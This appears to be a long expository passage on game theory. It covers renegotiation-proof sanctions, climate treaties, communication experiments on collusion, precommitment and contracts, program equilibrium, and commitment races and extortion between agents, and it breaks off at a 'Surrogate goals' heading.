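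Regional treaties can limit the number of punishers too. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) uses weak renegotiation-proofness to compare one global treaty with two regional ones. In the model, as Hagen and Eisenack (2014) describe it, identical countries in two regions each decide whether to sign their own region's agreement. Two agreements can sustain cooperation among more countries than a single agreement can.

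For instance, with the example's payoffs, suppose three players in each of two regions contribute and nobody else does. Each contributor gets 6 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.4. If one of them defects, only the other two in its region withhold during its penance. Four players, including the defector, then contribute, and the two punishers get 1.6 each. That is more than the 1.4 they would get after a pardon, so they refuse one. If the six had a single treaty under which all five others punished, each punisher would get only 0.4 and would prefer to forgive.

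In these models a country either cuts its emissions or doesn't. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, let countries choose any level of emissions and find that a Pareto-efficient treaty with full participation can still be weakly renegotiation-proof if δ is high enough. The abstract of their earlier discussion paper, *Pareto-efficient climate agreements*, concludes that negotiators need not choose between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one.

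That result is much more hopeful than Barrett's, but it rests on the weak definition, under which anyone who would lose by a pardon can block it. Bystanders still have a reason to buy out the punishers. Some models fitted to data on actual regions also give less favourable results. In *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse* (2010), Weikard, Dellink and van Ierland find that with one round of renegotiation, the only renegotiation-proof coalition is China and the United States. More frequent renegotiation allows larger coalitions, because members can punish defectors, but a coalition of all regions is still unstable.

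### Sanctions that leave the total unchanged

Bystanders object to a punishment because it reduces the shared good. Heitzig and colleagues avoid this by making the offender contribute more and everyone else less, so that the total stays the same. They call their rule Linear Compensation. Each player starts with an agreed target, and after every period the rule sets what the player owes next:

amount owed = target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

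A player's shortfall is how much less it contributed than it owed, and the fixed factor α sets how severe the sanction is. A player earns no credit for contributing more than it owes. Since the differences from the average add up to zero, the total owed never changes.

In the ten-player example, suppose players can contribute any amount and contributions beyond a total of 10 bring no benefit. Each player's target is 1. If one player contributes nothing, its shortfall is 1 and the average shortfall is 0.1. With α = 0.75, the offender must contribute 1.675 in the next period and the others 0.925 each, which still adds up to 10. The offender then gets 2.325 and every other player gets 3.075. At δ = 0.9, the offender's loss of 0.675 is worth about 0.61 when discounted to the time of the offence, slightly more than the 0.6 it gained by contributing nothing.

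Nine players now prefer the sanction to a pardon, whereas with two punishers only those two did. The offender also can't gain by paying for a pardon. The ten players get 30 in total whether or not they carry out the sanction, so compensating the others would take everything the offender would save. If the offender never contributed again, the others would keep lowering their own contributions, and the offender's payoff would gradually fall to about 2.8 per period.

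Heitzig and colleagues prove these properties for a general class of public-goods games. The players have complete information about costs and benefits, see all past contributions, and have already agreed on targets that add up to the best possible total. The cost of an extra unit must be the same for everyone, as it would be in an efficient market for emission permits. Under these assumptions, the rule is strongly renegotiation-proof. No group of any size can gain by departing from it after any history, which is a stricter requirement than coalition-proofness.

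The sanction is also proportional, so a small mistake leads to a small correction, and full cooperation returns one period after the offender makes that correction. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next obligation without reducing anyone else's. Heitzig and colleagues argue that this pushes the total above the efficient level, which gives the countries a shared reason to lower everyone's obligations. A country that never met its obligations would also escape punishment under the Kyoto rule.

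The most doubtful assumption is that contributions have no upper or lower limit. An offender that repeatedly falls short may come to owe more than it can deliver, and the others can reduce their contributions only so far. With such limits, whether the rule deters large offences depends on the payoffs and on δ. The rule also takes the targets as given. If the targets do not add up to the best total, players may renegotiate to improve them, though Heitzig and colleagues show that the players still have no shared reason to ignore a shortfall.

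### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishers are easy to find in the ten-player game because withholding a contribution saves money. The agreement even has to stop bystanders from joining in. Many other sanctions cost the punisher something. Suppose a group member can spend 0.2 to make an offender lose 1. Everyone benefits if the threat deters defection, but each member would rather have someone else pay the 0.2. If they all wait, nobody punishes the offender. This is second-order free-riding, in which players benefit from a rule's enforcement but leave the cost to others.

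One answer, familiar from subgame-perfect agreements, is to punish anyone who fails to punish. The agreement can name an enforcer for each offence and require another member to punish that enforcer for not acting. Punishing then lowers the enforcer's payoff by 0.2 today, while failing to punish lowers it by 1 in the next period, so δ only needs to be 0.2 or more. Naming the enforcer matters because it is hard to say who neglected a duty that falls on everyone.

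This deters an enforcer from backing down alone, but it is weak against a joint decision to drop the sanction. When the sanction falls due, dropping it would save the offender 1 and the enforcer 0.2. The other eight members would neither gain nor lose, so a small payment to each would get them to agree to drop it and leave the enforcer unpunished. If the enforcer's punishment did fall due, the group would have the same reason to cancel it. Adding more levels of punishment does not help, since each level relies on a sanction that nobody gains by carrying out.

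Rewarding the enforcer works better. If the enforcer receives the 1 that the offender loses, it gains 0.8 after costs and will not accept less than that for a pardon. As long as the offender has to pay for its own pardon, it pays at least 0.8, which is enough to deter a gain of 0.6 when δ is at least 0.75. The bystanders lose nothing from the sanction, so they have no reason to pay for the offender. But, as with an overlong penance, the enforcer has a reason to report offences that did not happen.

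Some people also punish without any such reward. Helland and Hovi cite a public-goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2000) in which a notable share of participants paid to punish non-contributors even though doing so could not raise their later earnings.

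## Experiments with people who can talk before they punish

Renegotiation theory predicts that people who can talk after one of them cheats will call off punishments that hurt them both, and that they will cheat more often because they expect this. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested both predictions on students. Those who could talk after someone cheated did call off many punishments, but they cheated less than students who could talk only before play.

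### A pricing game with one effective threat

In the experiment, two players act as rival firms for two periods. In each period, both choose a low, medium or high price at the same time. The table gives a player's own payoff in points, with 130 points worth one dollar.

| Own price | Period 1: rival low | Rival medium | Rival high | Period 2: rival low | Rival medium | Rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
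| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In the first period, a player whose rival charges the high price earns 114 by undercutting with the medium price and 60 by matching. If that period stood alone, the only equilibrium would be for both to charge the low price. In the second period, matching the rival's price is always best, so there are three equilibria, worth 30, 90 and 120 to each player. Cooper and Kühn derived these second-period payoffs from an infinitely repeated version of the first-period game, to represent the rest of a long relationship.

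Players who collude at the high price in both periods earn 60 + 120 = 180 each. A player who undercuts in the first period and then faces the low price in the second earns 114 + 30 = 144, so the threat of the low price deters cheating. The medium price is too mild a punishment, because the cheater would still earn 114 + 90 = 204. The only threat that works therefore cuts both players' second-period payoff from 120 to 30.

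As in Ray's two-period game, players who can talk between the periods should settle on the best equilibrium, here the high price, whatever happened in the first period. A player who cheated would then earn 234, so both would charge the low price in the first period and end up with 135 each. Penance can't sustain collusion, because no second-period equilibrium is better for the victim than for the offender. Cooper and Kühn chose the payoffs to make the prediction this clear-cut.

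### Collusion with and without a second conversation

The players, 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University, played the two-period game for 20 rounds, each time with a new, randomly chosen partner. In the first ten rounds nobody could send messages, and the little collusion there was died out. By round 10, 86 per cent of the students chose the low price in the first period and 4 per cent chose the high price. From round 11, what players could send their partners depended on which of the five groups they were in.

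| Messages from round 11 | Students | High price in period 1 by round 20 | Victims of cheating who still chose the high price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Almost nobody | Not applicable |
| Suggested prices for period 1 | 68 | Almost nobody | 9% |
| Suggested prices for period 1, and for period 2 depending on what happened in period 1 | 74 | 12% | 33% |
| Free chat before period 1 | 64 | 72% | 45% |
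| Free chat before period 1 and again before period 2 | 76 | Most students, with no decline since round 11 | 65% |

Victims here are students who kept an agreement to charge the high price while their partner broke it.

When participants could chat only before play, the share choosing the high price fell sharply until round 17 and then returned to about where it had started. Cooper and Kühn find in their *Online Appendix* that both changes are statistically significant. When participants could also chat between periods, and so renegotiate, the share did not fall. The two groups did not differ significantly in rounds 11 and 12, but the group that could renegotiate colluded significantly more in every later pair of rounds.

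The limited messages failed for a different reason. Students who could make their second-period price depend on the first period could have threatened the low price, but 90 per cent of their explicit threats named the medium price, which leaves cheating profitable. In free chat before play, every explicit threat named the low price.

Students with limited messages may have found it hard to agree because both had to send their suggestions at once and could not revise them. To check this, Cooper and Kühn (2016), in *Communication and Cooperation*, let students at Florida State University take turns sending messages. These students reached many more agreements but did not cooperate more, because their messages were no more likely to specify a punishment.

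### Threats and promises

To find out what made chat effective, Cooper and Kühn had two research assistants code the conversations without knowing the hypotheses. In the group that could chat only before play, students who received an explicit threat were an estimated 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Students who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. These are percentage-point differences in the probability of cheating, although Cooper and Kühn write "percent".

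The figures for sent messages are also only associations. A student may decide to cooperate and to threaten the partner as parts of one plan, in which case the threat doesn't cause the sender's honesty. The 40 points can't be a literal fall in the cheating rate, because only 35 per cent of students cheated when nobody had made an explicit threat, compared with 10 per cent when someone had. In the online appendix's linear models, which allow for lasting differences between students, sending a threat goes with 23 to 27 points less cheating, receiving one with 22 to 29 points less, and sending a promise with about 13 points less.

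Receiving a promise had no significant effect. Threats mattered more over time because students learned to use them, which helps explain why collusion recovered in the last rounds. Hardly anyone made threats in round 11, so they do not explain why collusion was high then.

### Reproach in place of a price war

Students who could chat between periods responded to cheating much as renegotiation theory predicts. After one player cheated, 89 per cent of the conversations included a proposal that both charge the high price. Of the pairs who heard this proposal, 64 per cent did so, compared with 14 per cent of the pairs who did not hear it. In the last five rounds, 75 per cent of victims charged the high price after being cheated, compared with 39 per cent in the group that could chat only before play.

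Students therefore gained by cheating. In rounds 15 and 16, a student who broke an agreement earned an average of 35 points more over the two periods than one who kept it. The students should have noticed this and started to cheat, but most of them did not.

Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second conversation also let victims tell the offender off. Victims did so in 73 per cent of cases, often with obscenities that the instructions had asked them to avoid. One of the milder messages was "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Offenders apologized in almost half of the conversations. Earlier experiments had found similar effects. Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players in a public-goods game send each other disapproval points that cost nobody any money. Cooperation rose, though the effect faded sooner than in the pricing game.

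Reproach fits renegotiation theory better than it may seem to. A victim who charges the low price may give up 90 points, but a victim who insults the offender gives up nothing and may enjoy it. As with penance, the two then have no shared reason to cancel the punishment. The experiment contradicts only a prediction based on money alone.

Some victims used both punishments. Of those who reproached the offender, 42 per cent also punished with a lower price, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not reproach. But for the group as a whole, reproach replaced monetary punishment in the sense that monetary punishments were weaker and there was less cheating.

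The evidence that students feared reproach is indirect. Cooper and Kühn divide the 76 students into 20 who received a reproach at least once and 56 who never did. The 56 broke only 2 per cent of their agreements to collude. When a partner cheated them, they reproached the partner 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that they thought a reproach would hurt. The 20 broke 49 per cent of their agreements overall and 52 per cent after their first reproach, so being reproached did not make them cheat less.

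This division is partly circular, since people who keep their agreements give nobody a reason to reproach them. The 56 may simply have been honest, but honesty alone would not explain why students from the same university cheated more when they could chat only before play, even though the groups had behaved alike in the first ten rounds. Something about the second conversation kept people honest, perhaps fear of an insult or reluctance to face the partner and explain oneself. The experiment doesn't show which.

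The effect of threats supports the same conclusion. Vague threats to punish cheating reduced it by about 25 points in the group with two conversations but had no significant effect in the group with one. This makes sense if the threatened punishment was a quarrel, because a vague threat is enough to warn of a quarrel but is a poor way to announce a price war.

### How far the result reaches

The group that matters most for the test has the least data from the final rounds. Cooper and Kühn stopped every session after two hours, so one of this group's three sessions ended after 16 rounds, another ended after 18, and only one reached round 20. They report little change over time within each session, so a collapse in the missing rounds is unlikely. The comparison of how often victims punished uses 99 cases of cheating with one conversation and 65 with two.

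Two periods may also be too few to capture a long relationship. At Florida State, Cooper and Kühn tried a three-period version in which the first two periods have the same structure, so that students could more easily see how one affects the next, but cooperation hardly changed. Because partners changed every round, no version tests what happens when the same two people cheat, forgive and quarrel repeatedly. Reproach might lose its force with repetition, or it might gain force when it comes from someone the offender must keep dealing with.

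Cooper and Kühn think the balance between honest and dishonest players might also be different in companies, because companies select their staff and people there answer to colleagues rather than to a rival firm. People who see breaking a pricing agreement as part of the game, like bluffing in poker, may not mind being called liars.

### Experiments in which later talk did harm

*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) reports a result closer to the theory. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game with two equilibria, one of them better for both players. As in the pricing game, the worse equilibrium can serve as a punishment.

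Messages before play raised cooperation when the players couldn't communicate between the two games. The effect was significantly smaller when they could. An earlier version, Andersson and Wengström (2011), reported a significant effect only when later communication was impossible. The published comparison is better evidence because it tests the difference between the two conditions directly. Andersson and Wengström suggest that people believe a threat less when they know everyone will get another chance to talk.

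The most likely reason the results conflict is that the experiments allowed different kinds of messages. According to Cooper and Kühn, Andersson and Wengström's subjects could send only a limited set of messages, so victims could propose a fresh start but could not say what they thought of the offender.

A rough calculation for the pricing game shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose that a victim carries out the low-price punishment with probability p, and that the offender dislikes the expected reproach as much as losing r points. If the partner keeps the agreement, cheating gains 54 points when the victim forgives it, and the punishment takes away 90. Cheating is then unprofitable if

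90p + r ≥ 54.

Without reproach, victims must punish at least 60 per cent of the time to deter defection. Talk between the periods lowers p, the probability that a victim punishes. If r, the number of points a defector would give up to avoid reproach, is zero, talk can only weaken deterrence. If talk also allows reproach, it can strengthen or weaken deterrence. In the last five rounds of the group with two conversations, roughly 25 per cent of victims charged less than the high price. With p at 25 per cent, r has to be at least 31.5 points, or about 24 cents. Many people would pay 24 cents to avoid being sworn at, but it is much less clear that reproach would deter someone who stood to gain thousands of dollars.

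Cooper and Kühn have some evidence for this account. In a follow-up, they kept the limited messages that could depend on the first period and added a message between the periods about the intended second-period price. The level of collusion did not change. This fits the idea that chat helps by allowing reproach, but it is a weak test of whether renegotiation does harm, because collusion in that setting had already fallen so low that later talk could reduce it little further.

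A better test would give all players free chat before the first period. Between periods, some pairs could chat freely and others could only propose prices. If reproach is what protects collusion, collusion should survive in the pairs who chat and decline in the pairs who can only propose prices. Repeating the test with larger payoffs would show how strong a temptation reproach can outweigh.

### When nobody can be sure who cheated

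Reproach also depends on knowing who cheated. In the pricing game each player sees what the other did, but partners in a joint project may see only whether it succeeded, and it can fail even when both worked hard. Game theorists call this imperfect public monitoring. An agreement that punishes failure will then sometimes punish partners who did nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to cancel the punishment. Anyone accused of shirking can also blame bad luck.

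*An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, 2016) compares efficiency with renegotiation-proofness. The two can conflict because the most profitable equilibrium may rely on punishments that both partners would rather skip.

People sometimes carry out such punishments. Kloosterman (2020), in *Repeated partnerships with multiple equilibria and imperfect monitoring*, studied partnerships that last a known number of periods, where both partners working and both shirking are equilibria of the single-period game. After enough failed projects, his subjects switched to shirking for good, although they could have returned to an equilibrium in which both worked. This is evidence against the idea that people settle on the better equilibrium without talking, but not against the prediction that they would if they talked.

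Renegotiation theory also does not always predict that talk will harm cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) construct renegotiation-proof equilibria for indefinitely repeated games in which players can communicate, both when players observe each other's actions exactly and when they share a noisy signal. In such games, unlike in the pricing game, continued cooperation among people who keep talking would not contradict the theory.

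These tests also can't show how people would punish cheating if no one cheats. *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* addresses this by asking participants in a repeated market game for their whole strategies and recording when they revise them. Experimenters can then see punishments that players intend but never carry out.

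## Precommitment: taking away the option to back down

Penance, fines and Linear Compensation survive renegotiation because someone who can block a pardon benefits from the punishment. Many threats have no such beneficiary. In Rasmusen's entry game, the incumbent gets 50 by sharing the market and 0 by starting a price war, and the war hurts the entrant too. A threat like this can still deter if whoever makes it gives up the option to back down.

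Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the theory of bargaining, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he first thought of it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

To deter the other side, a commitment has to be irreversible, visible and in place before the other side moves. In the entry game, if the incumbent destroys its own option to share the market and the entrant sees this before deciding, the entrant expects to lose 10 by entering. It stays out, and the incumbent gets 300. If the incumbent binds itself only after the entrant has come in, it gets 0 instead of 50. If it binds itself beforehand but in secret, an entrant who expects to share the market comes in, and the result is a war neither wanted. If the incumbent can reverse the step,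 the entrant can work out that it will do so after entry, so it enters anyway.

### How certain a sanction has to be

Suppose a member of a group can gain 10 by breaking a rule, and the others detect a breach half the time. The sanction costs the offender 40. A member who weighs expected gains against expected losses will keep the rule if

detection probability × execution probability × sanction > gain.

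With these numbers, 0.5 × 40 × the execution probability must exceed 10, so the execution probability must exceed 0.5. A sanction above 20 is enough if execution is certain, but it must exceed 80 if the enforcer follows through only a quarter of the time. The condition assumes that offenders keep their gain even when caught and that the sanction is immediate. A sanction that comes one period later must be larger by a factor of 1/δ.

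Precommitment makes the enforcer more likely to carry out the sanction. A group could make the sanction harsher instead, but a harsher sanction often hurts the enforcer more, as in the Cournot duopoly, so the enforcer is less likely to carry it out.

### Who could still undo it

*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a lecture outline, lists several ways to make a commitment credible, including burning bridges, delegating the decision and changing one's own payoffs. Their effectiveness depends on who could still undo the commitment and what they would gain. In the examples below, carrying out the sanction of 40 reduces the enforcer's payoff by 5.

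The enforcer can post a deposit that it loses if it fails to punish. Any deposit above 5 stops the enforcer from backing down alone, but the offender would pay up to 40 to escape the sanction. With a deposit of 10, the enforcer would accept anything above 5 for a pardon, since it would lose the 10 but save the 5 that punishing costs. If the offender can bargain the price down that far, it escapes the sanction for about 5 and is not deterred. To deter defection, the price of a pardon has to exceed 20, which takes a deposit above 25. A deposit above 45 rules out a pardon, because the lost deposit would exceed what the enforcer and offender together save by avoiding the punishment.

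These figures depend on nobody being able to waive the forfeit. If it goes to a third party who can waive it, that party will accept a small payment to let the enforcer keep the deposit, because it gets nothing if the enforcer punishes. The enforcer, the defector and the third party then share a gain of 45 from the pardon, however large the deposit is. The forfeit should therefore go to someone who cannot take part in the bargaining.

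Potential offenders can also post deposits. If a member posts 40 and the victim receives it after a breach, the victim will not give up the claim for less than 40, so even a negotiated pardon costs the offender the full sanction. If the rules destroy the money instead, the victim has no reason to insist on the penalty, and whoever holds the deposit can return it at no cost to anyone. But paying the victim, like an overlong penance, rewards false reports.

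A punisher can also delegate the sanction to an agent with different incentives, such as a debt collector who keeps part of what he collects. He wants to carry out the threat even when his client would rather forgive. This commitment fails if the client dismisses him or the offender pays him more than he would collect.

With automatic execution, a program seizes the deposit as soon as a detector reports a breach. Nobody has to decide to punish, so nobody can back down at that step. But the program's maintainer can still change it, the detector's operator can suppress the report, and whoever receives the money can return it.

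Even without a commitment device, an enforcer who faces many potential offenders may punish one to protect its reputation and deter the rest. Suppose the enforcer would lose 15 from each further offence. Pardoning one offender saves it 5, so it will not do so for free if it expects even one more offence as a result. But the offender and the enforcer together gain 45 from a pardon, so if the offender can pay, the enforcer will refuse every offer only if it expects more than three further offences. Others must also learn of the pardon, because a secret one would not damage the enforcer's reputation. Political leaders who make public threats face a similar penalty if their supporters punish them for backing down, which political scientists call an audience cost.

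### Why a contract is not enough

A contract to punish defection may not bind the enforcer, because courts enforce contracts at the request of a party, and the parties can cancel a contract if they all agree. If the enforcer and the offender are the only parties and both lose from the sanction, they will cancel the contract after the breach. It binds them only if cancelling requires the consent of someone who gains more from the sanction than the others would pay for that consent.

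In the entry game, suppose the incumbent's owner promises a manager a bonus of 5 for fighting any entrant. Once an entrant has come in, the manager prefers to fight. But a fight would leave the owner with −5, while sharing the market would bring in 50. The owner can therefore offer the manager 6 to tear up the contract, which leaves the manager with 6 instead of 5 and the owner with 44 instead of −5. An entrant who foresees this offer will enter despite the contract.

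A manager with a larger stake of his own would refuse to back down. Suppose he also owns a supplier that would earn 60 from a price war. The firm's owner gains only 50 by avoiding the war, which is too little to buy the manager's consent. But the entrant also gains 50 if the incumbent shares the market (40 instead of −10). If the entrant can contribute to the payment, the manager's stake has to exceed 100 for him to refuse.

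Another problem with contracts is that a rival may see that a firm has hired a manager without seeing the terms. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) cites two views of such unobserved delegation. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that it could not really change the equilibrium of a game. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats.

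The entry game suggests how these views fit together. Without a manager, the entrant staying out for fear of a fight is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. A manager whose secret contract rewards fighting would fight, so the same outcome becomes subgame perfect, and the contract costs the owner nothing as long as the entrant stays out. But in another equilibrium, the entrant expects an ordinary contract and enters, and the owner, expecting entry, signs one. Secret delegation therefore deters only an entrant who already expects the contract to reward fighting. If the owner and manager can renegotiate after entry, even the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out disappears.

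### Commitment power that nobody can see

A related difficulty arises when everyone can read the contract but only one party knows how much it would lose by breaking it. Li (2026) studies this case in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, where a borrower offers an investor an interest rate. After the investment, the borrower either repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her endowment and gives it to the investor. A large endowment makes her promise more credible because she would lose more by defaulting, but the investor can't see how large it is.

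In Li's example, if everyone knows that a borrower's endowment is at least 0.75, she offers 50 per cent interest, raises 0.5 and earns 0.25. If everyone knows that her endowment is only 0.1, she cannot credibly promise more than about 9 per cent, so she raises about 0.09 and earns about 0.08. When endowments are hidden and some borrowers have only 0.1, all borrowers earn about 0.08, even those with large endowments.

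To see why, suppose that 80 per cent of borrowers are strong, meaning they have large endowments, and that all borrowers offer a rate of 50 per cent. The investor puts in 0.2, the strong borrowers repay and earn 0.1, and the weak ones default and earn 0.3. Now a borrower offers just under 20 per cent. An investor who was sure of repayment would still put in almost 0.2, so a strong borrower would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would default at either rate and cares only about how much she can raise, and the lower offer would raise slightly less. Only a strong borrower could gain from the lower offer, so the investor should conclude that it comes from one, and the original arrangement breaks down. Economists call this way of interpreting unexpected offers the Intuitive Criterion.

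The strong borrowers can't keep this advantage. If an offer persuaded investors to put in more than they would give a borrower they knew was weak, weak borrowers would imitate it and default. Li proves that the only terms that survive are those a weak borrower would offer openly. So disclosure helps only if it improves the worst case that the other side has to consider. If a credit rating sorts borrowers into bands, for example, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of her band.

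Li's model is about promises to pay, so it applies to threats only by analogy. An enforcer who would lose a great deal by backing down, but can't prove it, may deter no better than one who would lose little. In that case, a verified minimum deposit would help, but a larger private one would not. Li also models only a single transaction, and notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, so hidden commitment may matter more among parties who meet again.

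### Programs that read each other

If players act through computer programs, each program can read the other and respond to what it would do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit programs at the same time to a computer, which runs them to choose the players' actions. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's example for the prisoner's dilemma works as follows:

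1. Compare the other player's program with this one, character by character.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 2 in the standard game. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so they cooperate even though they play the game only once. R. Preston McAfee described a program of this kind in 1984.

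Tennenholtz extends the idea to any number of players. Each program contains the agreed actions and, for every player, a set of actions that hold that player to their floor. It checks the other programs in turn and, if one differs, punishes that player with those actions. This lets the players sustain any payoffs at or above their floors that they can produce by independently choosing or randomizing their actions.

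The programs detect a deviation and respond to it in the same step, which leaves no time to call off the punishment, so threats that fail in a repeated game can work here. In the Cournot duopoly, for example, two programs that threaten to flood the market can sustain a split that gives one firm only a tenth of the profit. Renegotiation rules out that split in a repeated game. Tennenholtz points out, however, that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they choose. If the owners can see the output and override it, they must again decide whether to punish.

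The program above is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one space will defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates how the other program acts against it and copies the result. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. At ε = 0.1, their simulations end after about ten steps on average. A program that always defects against it then gets 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3, compared with 2 from cooperating.

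With three players, the simulations can multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1. Even with two players, Oesterheld's method supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs can find these proofs even if their code differs. Simulation is easier to implement than proof search and also works against programs that are hard to interpret.

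### Lawyers, lotteries and mediators

Kalai and colleagues treat programs, lawyers and advertisements as commitment devices, each of which sets a player's action based on the other player's device. Devices that respond to the other player's action instead can lead to contradictions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If each shop's price depends on the competitor's advertisement rather than the competitor's price, each pair of advertisements determines one pair of prices.

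Their simplest example is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can act alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the standard payoffs, a spouse whose partner has hired a flexible lawyer gets the following:

| Choice | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
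| Hire a flexible lawyer | Both sides cooperate | 2 |
| Hire a tough lawyer | Both sides are aggressive | 0 |
| Act alone and cooperate | Only the partner's side is aggressive | −1 |
| Act alone and be aggressive | Both sides are aggressive | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is the best reply, and it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the partner does. The arrangement works only if each lawyer knows the other's type and the clients cannot change their instructions afterwards.

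Under the commitment folk theorem, every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of voluntary devices that can sustain every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least the floor. This includes payoffs that need a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's programs can't produce. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If both give way, each gets 0. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they randomize separately, the most they can both average is 3.125. If they use a fair lottery to decide who gives way, each averages 5.

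Kalai and colleagues show how to run the lottery without a trusted third party. Each player submits the agreed plan and a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below 0.5, player 1 fights and player 2 gives way. Otherwise, player 2 fights and player 1 gives way. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the odds. A player who submits a different plan faces a fight and gets at most 2.

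A mediator can also act for players who choose to let it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both sign up, and defect for a player who signs up alone. A player whose partner has signed up then gets 2 by joining and at most 0 by staying out. The mediator's operator must follow the announced rule, and players must be unable to withdraw once they know who has signed up. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a similar device in 2006, but looked for outcomes where no group of players could gain by deviating together. Researchers have since offered mediators and contracts to AI agents in experiments.

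All these devices leave the players with many possible agreements and no guarantee that they will choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if both sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to do so if they can talk first.

### What false alarms cost

A commitment that rules out pardons also rules them out for members who were wrongly accused. In the example with a gain of 10 and a sanction of 40, suppose the detector wrongly reports 2 per cent of the members who keep the rule each period. If sanctions are carried out automatically, each honest member loses an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 per period. Over 100 periods, a group of ten honest members would receive about 20 false sanctions. The members would lose 800 in total, and the enforcers would lose another 100.

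Errors also weaken deterrence slightly, because a member who keeps the rule can still be punished. A breach raises the probability of detection from 0.02 to 0.5, so only the difference of 0.48 deters. If execution is certain, the sanction must exceed about 20.8 instead of 20.

Reducing the sanction from 40 to that minimum cuts an honest member's loss from 0.8 to about 0.42 per period. Keeping the sanction at 40 but imposing it at random, just over half the time, results in the same loss. As long as the enforcer treats correct and false reports alike, no combination of sanction size and probability that still deters defection can reduce the loss further.

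To do better, the group needs a more accurate detector or a review that tells the innocent from the guilty. At a sanction of 40, a review that clears every innocent member still preserves deterrence even if it mistakenly releases almost half of the guilty. But a review gives someone the power to cancel sanctions, so the group has to choose a reviewer who gains nothing by releasing the guilty.

The problem gets worse the better the threat works. If nobody breaks the rule, every sanction falls on an innocent member, and everyone knows it. The group then has a strong reason to dismantle the system that deters defection.

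### Extortion and incompatible demands

An agent can use precommitment to extort others as well as to deter defection. In one version of the standard prisoner's dilemma, player 1 submits a program first and player 2 can read it. Player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.4 if player 2's program always cooperates, and defects otherwise. Player 2 averages 0.2 by always cooperating and at most 0 by doing anything else. If player 2 cares only about its payoff, it will therefore always cooperate, and player 1 will average 2.6.

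Making programs more transparent can therefore do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Kovarik and colleagues that being able to simulate other agents, at some loss of payoff, can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle. In other situations, this ability can leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible.

If both players submit the extortionate program at the same time, both defect and get 0, because neither program always cooperates. Ordinary bargaining can fail the same way. Suppose two sides are dividing 10, and each can commit to accepting no less than 7 before it knows whether the other has done so. If neither commits, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both commit, they reach no deal and get nothing. In the only equilibrium that treats the two sides alike, each commits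 with probability 0.4. They fail to agree 16 per cent of the time and average 4.2 each, less than the 5 they would get if neither could commit.

If each side can see the other's commitment, the side that commits first gets 7, so both have a reason to hurry. This is called a commitment race. A side that hurries has less time to find out what the other wants or whether the other has already committed, so the race makes a collision more likely.

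Equilibrium analysis can hide this danger because it assumes that each side correctly predicts what the other will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead studies players who may be wrong about each other's programs. It cites a result by Matthew Rabin that negotiators can be sure of a particular minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies, but not if they may be mistaken about them.

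A potential victim could commit never to give in to threats. This discourages an extortionist who learns of the commitment before committing to a threat. If the extortionist has already committed to carrying out a threat, the victim refuses and the extortionist carries it out.

### Surrogate goals

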